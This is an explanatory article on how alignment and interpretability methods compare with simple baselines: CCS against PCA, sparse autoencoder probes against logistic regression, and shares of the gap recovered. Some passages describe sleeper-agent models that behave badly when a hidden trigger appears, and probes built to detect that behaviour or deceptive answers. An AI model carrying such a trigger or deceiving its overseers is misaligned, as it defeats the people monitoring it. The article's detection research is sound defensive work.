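# Simple Baselines and Quick Verdicts on AI Alignment Methods

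## What is a simple baseline, and what can a comparison with one show?

A simple baseline is a well-understood, easy-to-run method that researchers try on the same task as a new method, to see how much the new one adds. Such comparisons are common throughout machine learning. They have been especially important in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, because several of its best-known methods looked strong until researchers compared them with simpler ones. Contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method that looks for a "truth direction" inside a language model without using labels, lost much of its standing after a comparison with principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. Sparse autoencoders, for some years the most popular tool for analyzing a model's internals, lost standing in a similar way after comparisons with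 logistic regression.

### The basic methods

A language model processes text by passing vectors of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word) and at each layer, the model computes a vector *h* with *d* entries. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, *d* is 2,304. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, meaning fixed combinations of entries, that track a concept such as "this review is positive". The toy examples below use *d* = 2.

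A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to detect a labelled property. Alain and Bengio introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). With two classes the usual choice is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the entries into a probability:

p(property present | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* until the probabilities fit the labelled examples. For example, training on film reviews might yield w = (2, −1) and b = 0. A review with activation (1.5, 1) then gets a weighted sum of 2, which gives a 0.88 probability that it is positive. A review with activation (0.2, 1.4) gets a sum of −1, which gives a probability of 0.27. The probe takes so little compute that it remains the standard starting point. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists linear probes,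 with the score averaged over all tokens, among the baselines for its more elaborate classifiers. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It centres the activations on their mean and finds the direction along which they vary most. Each later direction is the one with the most variation among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. The solution is exact and fast to compute. But the largest variation may have nothing to do with the concept of interest. For example, if the reviews range from ten words to a thousand, the first component may well track length, with sentiment appearing only in the ninth.

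An even simpler baseline is the difference in means, which is the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it. If positive reviews average (2, 1) and negative ones (0, 1), the direction is (2, 0). This method can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe how, in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues wanted to detect when a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave badly when a hidden trigger appears in the input, had been triggered. They took a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, and subtracted the average activations. Scores along this direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

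Researchers can also use the same directions for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, or otherwise editing them, while it runs. Adding a vector gives h′ = h + αv, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength. With v = (2, 0) and α = 0.5, an activation of (0.5, 3) becomes (1.5, 3), and if the direction works as intended, the model then writes more favourable text. Researchers have used such vectors to make models refuse requests more or less often. Asking for favourable text in the prompt is a much older method, so prompting is an obvious baseline for steering.

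The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most elaborate tool on this list. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes a strength z_j for every latent, nearly all of them zero; a decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction d_j and adds up the results to get a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

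L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_j|

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many latents, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Suppose two latents with strengths 3.1 and 0.8 leave a squared error of 0.50, and λ is 0.1. The loss is 0.50 + 0.39 = 0.89. Bringing in a third latent at strength 0.6 would cut the error to 0.45 but raise the penalty to 0.45, for a total of 0.90, so training leaves it at zero. Developers also usually fix the length of each direction, since otherwise the network could shrink its strengths, lengthen its directions to compensate, and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser.

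Dictionaries used in practice are large. One of the SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) has about 131,000 latents, of which around 114 are active at a time. An automatic labelling procedure described one of these latents as detecting "mentions of living rooms". SAEs are attractive because they can find such a concept without anyone deciding beforehand to look for it, whereas a linear probe finds only what someone has labelled.

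### Three kinds of comparison

People use "baseline" for comparisons that serve different purposes, and mistaking one kind of result for another causes a lot of confusion.

A rival baseline is a simpler method that a practitioner could use instead of the new one, so comparing the two helps show whether the new method is worth using. Kantamneni and colleagues built a careful version of this comparison, which they call the "quiver of arrows". They imagine a practitioner who already has five ways to classify activations, including logistic regression, PCA followed by regression, and a small neural network. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and scores it on test data. The experimenters then repeat the process with an SAE-based probe as an additional option. The change in test score measures how much the SAE helps that practitioner, which on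 average is not much. Unlike a head-to-head comparison, this design can show that a method is useful even if it loses on average, because it may still win on a recognisable subset of tasks.

An ablation is the new method with one component removed, and comparing the two shows what that component contributes. (Interpretability researchers also use the word for switching off part of the model under study.) In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a much weaker model, about the level of GPT-2, as an analogy for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. On language tasks, plain training typically recovered about half of the performance difference between the weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that rewards GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The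 plain version is the ablation, so the extra term contributed about thirty percentage points.

A null baseline randomizes the part of a system that is supposed to carry the meaning, to show what score the metric gives without it. In a classic example from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without the proper statistical correction appeared to show brain regions responding to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect with a language model whose weights are all random. A simple probe on the model's activations still classified the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with nontrivial accuracy. To support a claim that a trained model "has learned" sentiment, a probe on that model needs to beat this accuracy, not just the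 50% expected from guessing.

Another way to build a null is to randomise the labels instead of the model's weights, as Hewitt and Liang did in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe powerful enough to memorise arbitrary labels does well on both and so has low selectivity. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), one task requires tracking whether a count is odd or even. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 0.498 and 0.502 accuracy on it, and probes trained on the true labels reached at least 0.9997. On another task the shuffled-label probes scored near 0.18, so an accuracy of 0.50 would be no better than the null on the first task but well above it on the second. A third option is to randomise part of the new method, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues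 (2026) did in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* when they froze an SAE's dictionary at random directions and trained only the rest.

The results of null baselines also need interpretation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* treats a random-label task as something that only the probe can learn, so that success on it measures the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by moving the same task from a trained model to one with random weights. Accuracy dropped substantially, so part of the score had come from the activations. A related problem may affect the sleeper-agent detector. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought that triggered and ordinary inputs might lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, the detector's 99% is a good result but poor evidence that the chosen direction means "I am doing something dangerous". Scoring a few hundred random directions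 would show how serious this problem is.

A method can pass some of these comparisons and fail another, as in this invented example. A team proposes a detector for deceptive answers that averages the activations over the whole answer and feeds the average to a deep neural network. It classifies 90% of test answers correctly. With shuffled labels it scores 50%, so it passes the null baseline and there is a real signal. In an ablation that uses only the last token instead of the average, it scores 78%, so the averaging matters. Then someone runs logistic regression on the same averages and gets 91%. The detector works and the averaging helps, but there is no reason to use the deep network instead of logistic regression.

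A method can clearly beat a rival and still barely beat a random baseline. Suppose a tool finds directions in a model and writes a description of each, and graders judge 80% of the descriptions sensible, against 60% for directions found by PCA. If random directions, described and graded the same way, score 79%, then the tool's score hardly depends on which directions it found, so beating PCA shows very little about them.

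### The share of the gap recovered

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, so researchers often report where a method falls between a floor and a ceiling:

share of the gap recovered = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Burns and colleagues introduced this measure to the weak-to-strong problem as "performance gap recovered", and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses it. Their floor is the weak supervisor's performance, and their ceiling is the performance of the strong model trained on correct labels. A share of 0 means the method did no better than the floor, and 1 means it closed the gap completely.

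The number depends on the two reference points as much as on the method. In each of the invented cases below, the method gets 81% of answers right.

| Floor | Ceiling | Share recovered | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 0.70 | starting case |
| 45% | 90% | 0.80 | weak floor, such as a carelessly written prompt |
| 75% | 90% | 0.40 | strong floor, such as a well-tuned probe |
| 60% | 84% | 0.88 | low ceiling, from a poorly trained reference model |
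| 60% | 80% | 1.05 | ceiling below the method itself |

So a team can truthfully report anything from 0.40 to "better than the ceiling" for identical work. The same arithmetic applies to SAE research. Barez and colleagues describe a "loss recovery" score whose floor is the model's performance after an experimenter replaces its activations with zeros, their average, or noise. For example, a model's loss might rise from 2.0 to 2.5 when the SAE's reconstructions replace the true activations. The SAE has then recovered 95% if using zeros raises the loss to 12, but only 83% if using the average raises it to 5.

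The share is also more sensitive to error when the gap between floor and ceiling is narrow. An error of one point in the method's score changes the share by about 0.03 when the gap is 30 points, but by 0.5 when it is 2 points. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports ceilings as low as 7.4% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, which leaves hardly any gap to recover. The paper also warns that the measure is invalid when the weak model beats the ceiling. For example, with a floor of 80, a ceiling of 78 and a method at 76, both differences are negative, so the share is 2.0 even though the method scored lowest of the three. Anyone who quotes a share should therefore also give the floor, ceiling and method scores.

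### What makes a comparison fair

Both methods should get the same data, model and layer. Korznikov and colleagues gave their trained and partly random SAEs identical initial values, data order and settings, so that only the frozen part differed. Often the match is looser. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, discuss a benchmark for steering a model's output language on which a plain difference in means scored 84.5 and an SAE-based version scored 42.3. The two entries worked at different layers, so the survey rightly concludes that the benchmark shows which pipeline is better, but not that the SAE made the other one worse.

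The condition people most often overlook is that a method and its baseline should have the same information. Logistic regression learns from labelled examples, so it serves as a ceiling for a method that uses no labels. That method should be compared with another that uses none, such as PCA. The amount of text each classifier reads also matters. A classifier that reads every token of a passage has more information than one that reads only the last token, and its apparent advantage can shrink when the baseline also reads the whole passage.

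A fair comparison also depends on tuning. Most methods have settings to choose, and a team tends to spend far more time on its own method's settings than on the baseline's. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for every baseline method they used. Trying the same number of settings for each method is only roughly fair, since some methods are more sensitive to their settings than others, but it is better than the usual practice of using the baseline's defaults.

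An independent test set guards against a subtler bias, which comes from picking the best of many variants. Suppose a team tries twenty variants that are all truly 80% accurate, and chance moves each measured score by about two points. The best of the twenty will typically measure close to 84%, and if the team chose it on the test data, the extra four points are luck. To avoid this, the team can choose a variant on validation data and then score it once on data that played no part in the choice. Burns and colleagues went somewhat further by holding back their largest model and about half of the language tasks throughout the project, although they checked their methods against correct answers many times during development. Choosing on validation data fails when those data do not resemble the test data. For their experiments with corrupted labels and shifted inputs, Kantamneni and colleagues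 dropped the selection step and compared two fixed methods.

Last, a comparison should state how much the results vary between runs. A one-point lead is not meaningful if changing the random seed, the number that fixes a run's arbitrary choices, moves each score by two points. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts variation across seeds, datasets and settings as a separate failure mode, which ordinary statistics can handle. *Refit the Probe* averaged its null over ten shufflings of the labels and three separately trained models. Korznikov and colleagues are less thorough. They report the spread over three seeds at one level of sparsity, but their main curves and interpretability score come from single runs. This is a common compromise because compute costs money, but it limits how small a difference one can take seriously.

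### Three claims about the record

Barez and colleagues list "missing baselines" among the persistent faults of interpretability research. They say many proposed methods have never been adequately compared with intuitive alternatives such as purely behavioural tests, random activations or single neurons. Complaints like this easily lead to a general story about alignment methods, which consists of three claims.

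One claim is that the fast negative verdicts came mainly from comparisons with baselines. This holds only if the comparisons came early and changed minds, and if other evidence, such as a theoretical objection or a failure on unfamiliar data, had not already done so. Another claim is that baselines were missing at first. Whether this is true depends on the kind of baseline, since a paper may include a thorough null but no rival, or a rival too weak to be a serious test. The most ambitious claim is that requiring baselines earlier would have prevented much unnecessary research, particularly during research bursts, when many researchers take up one new method at once. This claim is counterfactual, and it requires that the decisive comparison was feasible at the start, that people would have believed its result, and that the work done in the meantime was worth less than what the researchers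 would have done instead.

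## What did principal component analysis show about contrast-consistent search?

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction in a model's activations without using labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They were concerned that ordinary training can pull a model's output away from the truth. A model trained to imitate human text picks up common misconceptions, and one trained for human raters' approval may make errors the raters cannot spot. If the model's activations also contain what is true, researchers could read it from there. A probe trained on labels would cover only questions that people can already answer, but an unsupervised method might work on the others too.

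### How CCS works

The procedure turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For film reviews, the answers are "positive" and "negative". The experimenter runs both texts through the model and records the activation at the last token of each, which gives two vectors, h⁺ and h⁻.

These vectors differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth matters here, so CCS removes the effect of the final word by normalising the two groups separately. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. If "Yes" is the right answer to about half of the questions, this removes the effect of the word but not the effect of truth.

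A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true, using the same formula as logistic regression. Instead of fitting labels, training minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and the first term, for consistency, grows as their sum moves away from 1. A probe could make this term zero by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in the first case, so the answer is "Yes".

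The loss does not determine which side is "true", because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both readings of each probe and kept the better one, which uses a small amount of information from the test labels. They also sketched a way to identify the false side without that information. If two statements land on opposite sides, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the side where it lands is the false one.

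The paper argued that CCS should find truth rather than something else because truth has a special structure, and few other features in a language model are likely to be so consistent under negation. In early results across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer. Putting a string of absurdly wrong answers in front of the questions cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

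### The comparison in the original paper

The same paper reports two simpler methods that use the contrast pairs and the normalisation but not the CCS loss. Both first subtract h⁻ from h⁺ for every question. One runs PCA on these differences and classifies each question by the sign of its difference along the top component. The other, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, one on each side of zero.

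| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, corrected | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| Top principal component | 69.2 | 4.7 |
| Bimodal salience search | 69.8 | 4.3 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels (ceiling) | 83.7 | 2.4 |

In May 2023 the researcher Scott Emmons drew attention to these numbers. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) summarises his point that the simpler methods are about 97 to 98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that the contrast pairs account for much of CCS's performance and the consistency loss may matter little. PCA served here as an ablation as well as a baseline, because it kept the contrast pairs but removed the loss.

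The figures hold up, with some qualifications. The percentages compare raw accuracies, which makes PCA look better than it is, since a coin flip would be 70% as effective as CCS by that measure. Counting only the points above 50%, the top component has 19.2 and CCS has 21.2, a ratio of 91%. Compared with the models' own answers, the top component gains 2.0 points and CCS gains 4.0, so PCA achieves half of the improvement that the paper reported. Another table in the paper's appendix, which is supposed to cover the same setting, gives slightly higher scores of 70.1 for the top component and 70.2 for bimodal salience search.

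CCS's two-point lead over the top component is probably more than luck. The standard deviations in the table can't settle this, because they describe how much accuracy varies from one prompt to another. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of each mean at 0.8 points or less, so the lead would have a standard error of about 1.1 points if the errors were independent. But both methods answered the same questions, so their errors should partly cancel. CCS beat the top component on four of the five models in the average, by 1.8 to 4.8 points, and lost on the fifth, RoBERTa, by 2.5. It also won on a sixth model, T0, by 77.6 to 58.9, but Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the average because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

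Both methods classify a question by the sign of the difference between the scores of its two texts. CCS learns an offset *b* and the PCA version has none, but *b* raises both scores equally, so it never changes which text gets the higher probability. The lead therefore comes from the direction each method chooses, not from where it draws the line between "Yes" and "No". The loss also explains little of CCS's resistance to the absurd answers, because the simpler methods resisted them too. On UnifiedQA, the top component fell from 78.8 to 76.7, and bimodal salience search rose from 80.0 to 83.4.

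### Why PCA comes so close

At first sight the near-tie looks like a coincidence, since PCA contains no notion of negation or probability. A short calculation shows otherwise. Take any direction in activation space, and let X be the score of the normalised "Yes" text along it and Y the score of the "No" text. PCA on the differences looks for the direction with the largest variance of X − Y. Normalisation has made the averages of X and Y zero, so

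Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E means the average over questions. The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which is a form of confidence. The last is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. PCA on contrast pairs therefore already pursues both aims of the CCS loss.

Suppose that "Yes" is correct for half of the questions, and consider three directions:

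- Along the first, true texts score +1 and false texts score −1. Then E[X²] and E[Y²] are both 1 and E[XY] is −1, so the variance is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.
- Along the second, the scores are +0.5 and −0.5. They are still opposed but only half as confident, and the variance is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.
- Along the third, both texts of a pair get the same score, +1 for some questions and −1 for others. This could be a direction for the length of the review, which hardly changes with the final word. The variance is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

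PCA picks the first of these, as CCS would. Subtracting one half of each pair from the other cancels whatever they share, so a feature like length cannot become the top component of the differences, although it easily could in PCA on the raw activations.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, studied the same puzzle by removing parts of the CCS loss. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, using five datasets on which CCS works well. Probes trained with the full loss reached 87 to 100% accuracy. Those trained with only the confidence term reached 81 to 100%, and those trained with only the consistency term reached 60 to 70%. The consistency term, which gave the method its name, therefore contributed less than the confidence term, which Burns and colleagues had added to rule out a trivial solution.

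Variance again explains this, because a linear probe can give confident probabilities only along directions where activations lie far from zero. The confidence term therefore pushes the probe towards the leading principal components. On film reviews, probes trained with that term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component of the activations. The consistency term, by contrast, can be satisfied along a direction where nothing varies, since every probability there is close to 0.5 and each pair adds up to about 1 even if the probe has learned nothing.

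Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers from CCS and PCA question by question. Two unrelated methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of two-way questions by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). CCS and PCA agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts in every case they examined. The standard clustering algorithm k-means also did about as well as CCS on their main model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and varied much less between runs.

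### What PCA could not show

PCA on contrast pairs uses the same data, normalisation and scoring rule as CCS. A fault in any of these harms both methods, so comparing their results doesn't reveal it. It took other tests to find such faults.

In March 2023, Fabien Roger examined the scoring rule in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He found that untrained CCS probes, with random weights, averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. One reason is that the rule keeps the better of the two readings. A random direction that classifies 30% of answers correctly counts as 70%, so the expected score of a random probe is above 50%. CCS should therefore be compared with a random probe rather than with a coin flip. It still scored well above that baseline. One of its creators replied that going from 75% to 95% cuts the number of errors by a factor of five, and doubted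 that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. That doubt seems fair, as Roger used only two models and only datasets on which a supervised probe reaches at least 90%.

Roger also asked whether CCS finds *the* truth direction or merely one of many. He ran it twenty times, each time forcing the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy declined only slightly over all twenty. By contrast, removing the difference in means between true and false texts brought accuracy down to about 50% in one step. One direction thus held all the information about truth that a linear probe could use, and CCS had not found it. (Logistic regression seems to miss it to about the same extent.)

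He also found that good accuracy did not require a low loss. A probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4 has a loss of 0.2, and trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that on test data. A probe can be accurate despite a high loss because its answer depends only on the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Suppose a probe gives 0.99 to a true "Yes" and 0.90 to the false "No". The two probabilities badly contradict each other and the loss is about 1.6, but the average is 0.545, so the probe still answers correctly.

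A more basic doubt is whether the loss could identify truth even in principle. Farquhar and colleagues proved that it cannot. Take any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Let a probe output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it does not. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss vanish. The probe is perfectly consistent and confident, and has nothing to do with truth. A second theorem covers imperfect probes: for any probe and any such property, there is another probe that has the same loss and classifies questions by that property. (It uses a corrected loss that also counts probabilities near 1 as confident.)

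As the paper acknowledges, the proof shows that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. A model might have no direction for the parity of letters, for example. The paper therefore tested whether CCS goes wrong in practice, using film reviews with a distracting word added. Half of the texts, chosen at random, ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", with the same word for both texts in a pair. All the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well with the ordinary prompts, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% with the extra words. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the extra word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

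In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative" at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model tuned to follow instructions, the probes followed Alice's view only after the prompt repeated it several times. In a third version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers about companies, while the simpler methods, PCA and k-means, mostly stayed accurate.

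The Banana result is puzzling because a direction for "ends with Banana" gives both texts of a pair the same score, like the length direction above, so its variance should be zero. The explanation, from the discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' post about the paper, is that language models also encode combinations of features. Let *s* be +1 if the text contains the answer "positive" and −1 if it contains "negative", and let *b* be +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed. A direction for the product *s·b* scores *b* on one text of the pair and −*b* on the other. These scores are opposite and average to zero, so normalisation does not remove the direction, and it reaches the full variance of 4.

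Truth has the same form. If *t* is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, the answer is true when *s·t* is +1. PCA and the CCS loss distinguish the two products only by size, so both methods find the more prominent one. With Alice, the product shows whether the answer repeats the word she used. Farquhar and colleagues note that their probes may have detected this repetition rather than her opinion itself.

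If the distractor is visible in the activations, better normalisation can help. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately. Within the group that ends in Banana, *s·b* equals *s*, which is constant in each half, so subtracting the averages removes it. Schouten and Bloem report that this improved both CCS and PCA in several settings. But once the most salient difference is removed, the next most salient takes its place, and the cluster-norm paper points out that this need not be knowledge either.

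*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed that normalisation also introduces a hidden dependence on labels. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct half the time. Suppose instead that "No" is correct for nine questions out of ten, and that true texts score +1 and false texts −1. The "Yes" texts then average −0.8. After subtraction, the nine false ones score only −0.2, so a little noise can push them to the wrong side of zero. The variance of X − Y along the truth direction also falls from 4 to 1.44, which a distractor's variance can more easily exceed. If "No" is always correct, subtraction removes the truth signal entirely.

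In experiments, CCS held up better than this toy example suggests. Its performance dropped considerably on film reviews once the split reached 20/80, and on a dataset of textual inferences only at about 10/90. Still, the questions that matter most for safety may be far less balanced. The post gives the example of asking whether each plan an AI proposes would be catastrophic for humanity, to which the answer is hopefully almost always "no". A developer could rebalance the data, but would need to know the answers to do so, and CCS was supposed to work without them.

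### CCS as an eigenproblem

By 2025, CCS and PCA had become almost the same method. Schouten and Bloem rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard linear algebra problem whose exact solution is a ranked list of directions, each with a number (its eigenvalue) showing how well it meets some criterion. PCA is also an eigenproblem, with variance as the criterion. They argue that the criterion for CCS should be how strongly the two scores oppose each other relative to how much they vary anyway. Their difference version subtracts the ordinary variation, which leaves −2E[XY], the consistency part of the earlier formula. Their ratio version divides by the ordinary variation instead.

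The change matters when a direction has large scores that do not oppose each other. The last row of this table adds such a direction to the three above. On this direction, each text scores +2 or −2, independently of its partner.

| Direction | PCA | Difference version | Ratio version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and opposed | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Half-confident and opposed | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Identical scores | 0 | −2 | 0 |
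| Large but unrelated scores | 8 | 0 | 1 |

PCA returns the unrelated direction, and both new versions exclude it. Something like this seems to happen in real models. When the experimenters took activations from the answer word, as Burns and colleagues had done, PCA matched CCS to within a point on seven of nine datasets. When they used the full stop after the answer instead, PCA's top component scored 56, 51 and 53% on three datasets where the typical CCS probe scored 92, 98 and 93% and the difference version scored 93, 99 and 93%. The second or fourth component was at least 92% accurate on each of the three, but without labels nobody would know which component to use. The near-tie between PCA and CCS in 2022 therefore depended partly on where in the text the activations were taken.

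Solving the eigenproblem also gives the same result every time, whereas CCS depends on its random start. On one dataset of textual inferences, CCS ranged from 49 to 90% accuracy over thirty random starts, while the new method scored 82%. Its ranked list of directions can also show when a dataset contains more than one contrast. On COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, CCS usually scored little better than chance. Two eigenvalues stood out. The top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, a distracting contrast like Banana, but one that was already in the data. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

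CCS's accuracy therefore can't be credited to its loss function. Taking the direction of greatest variance recovers most of that accuracy in the original setting, and where PCA fails, a linear criterion works without the two-part loss or the random starts. The stronger claim, that consistency would single out what a model knows, failed because too many other features are just as consistent. Comparing CCS with PCA could not have shown this, because PCA picks up the same distractors.

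Contrast pairs have lasted much better than the loss. PCA, k-means and the eigenproblem all depend on them, and the 2024 sleeper-agent detector also used them, with a difference in means instead of a search. Farquhar and colleagues, despite their criticism, thought that contrastive activations might remain useful for interpretability. But the pairs' contribution is less certain than Emmons's argument suggests. Every unsupervised probe in the 2022 comparison used them, so although the table includes results without the loss, it has none without the pairs. Running PCA on the activations of the bare questions would supply the missing test.

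## Do sparse autoencoders beat logistic-regression probes?

Like CCS, a sparse autoencoder learns without labels, but researchers can then use some labelled examples to find the latents that best separate the classes and build a classifier from them. The natural baseline is logistic regression trained on the raw activations for the same examples.

### Why latents might make better probes

An SAE computes its latents from an activation, so it cannot add information, and it loses some because its reconstruction is imperfect. With plenty of clean training data, a probe trained directly on the activations should therefore usually do at least as well. The argument for SAE probes was that they might help when training data are scarce or misleading.

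An activation in Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2B, has about 3,500 entries. A linear classifier with that many weights can almost always fit 1,024 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Many directions fit equally well, and the training examples alone can't show which will work on new texts. A probe on 16 latents has only 17 numbers to adjust. If each latent stands for a concept, such a probe has to rely on a few concepts and has little room to fit chance patterns in the training set.

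Suppose the positive reviews in a training set all end with an exclamation mark. Logistic regression would probably find a direction that mixes praise with punctuation, and a practitioner couldn't spot the problem by looking at its 3,500 weights. An SAE might have one latent for praise and another for exclamation marks, so the practitioner could read their descriptions and delete the second.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

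To test this idea, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The tasks included determining whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a place is in Manhattan, and whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". For each text, they took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token, in the layer where ordinary probes worked best, and ran it through SAEs that Google had released for the model.

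To build each SAE probe, they computed every latent's average strength on the positive training examples and on the negative ones, then kept the *k* latents with the largest difference. For example, a latent that averages 2.1 on positives and 0.3 on negatives ranks above one that averages 5.0 and 4.6. They then fitted a logistic regression to only the latents they had kept, with *k* set to 16 for a probe that people can read or 128 for better performance. Scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

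With 1,024 balanced training examples, SAE probes gave no benefit. When the experimenters added them to the simulated practitioner's five existing methods, the validation data favoured an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. They had expected something like this under easy conditions, so they went on to four harder ones:

- **Scarce data.** They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024.
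- **Class imbalance.** They varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95%.
- **Label noise.** They flipped up to half of the training labels and tested on correct ones.
- **Distribution shift.** They trained on ordinary data for eight tasks and tested on 300 altered examples each, for instance with the text in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of data scarcity, class imbalance or label noise. Under distribution shift, where interpretable latents should have helped most, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

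With only a handful of training examples, several methods get a perfect validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke such ties in favour of the SAE probe. A poor result on these very small training sets may therefore partly reflect an arbitrary choice between methods. But they also compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probes had the lower mean score in every condition.

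Sparsity also did not help in the way the argument predicted. Probes improved as *k* grew, and SAEs with more active latents per token gave better probes than sparser ones. Across eight SAE architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs had slightly higher probing scores, but the trend was not statistically significant. The main results also held on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, although the distribution-shift tests were not repeated there.

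The latent for "mentions of living rooms" shows how an SAE probe can fail. It solved its task almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the experimenters translated the test sentences into French. They then had a language model translate "living room" into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Its description was accurate for English text, but the latent tracked an English expression rather than the idea of a living room.

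Spurious latents explained less of the drop in performance under distribution shift. On three tasks with poor results, a language model ranked the top eight latents by relevance, based on their descriptions. Dropping the less relevant latents raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, and did not help on the third. These gains are much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so most of that drop came from relevant latents that did not generalise.

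### From a positive post to a negative paper

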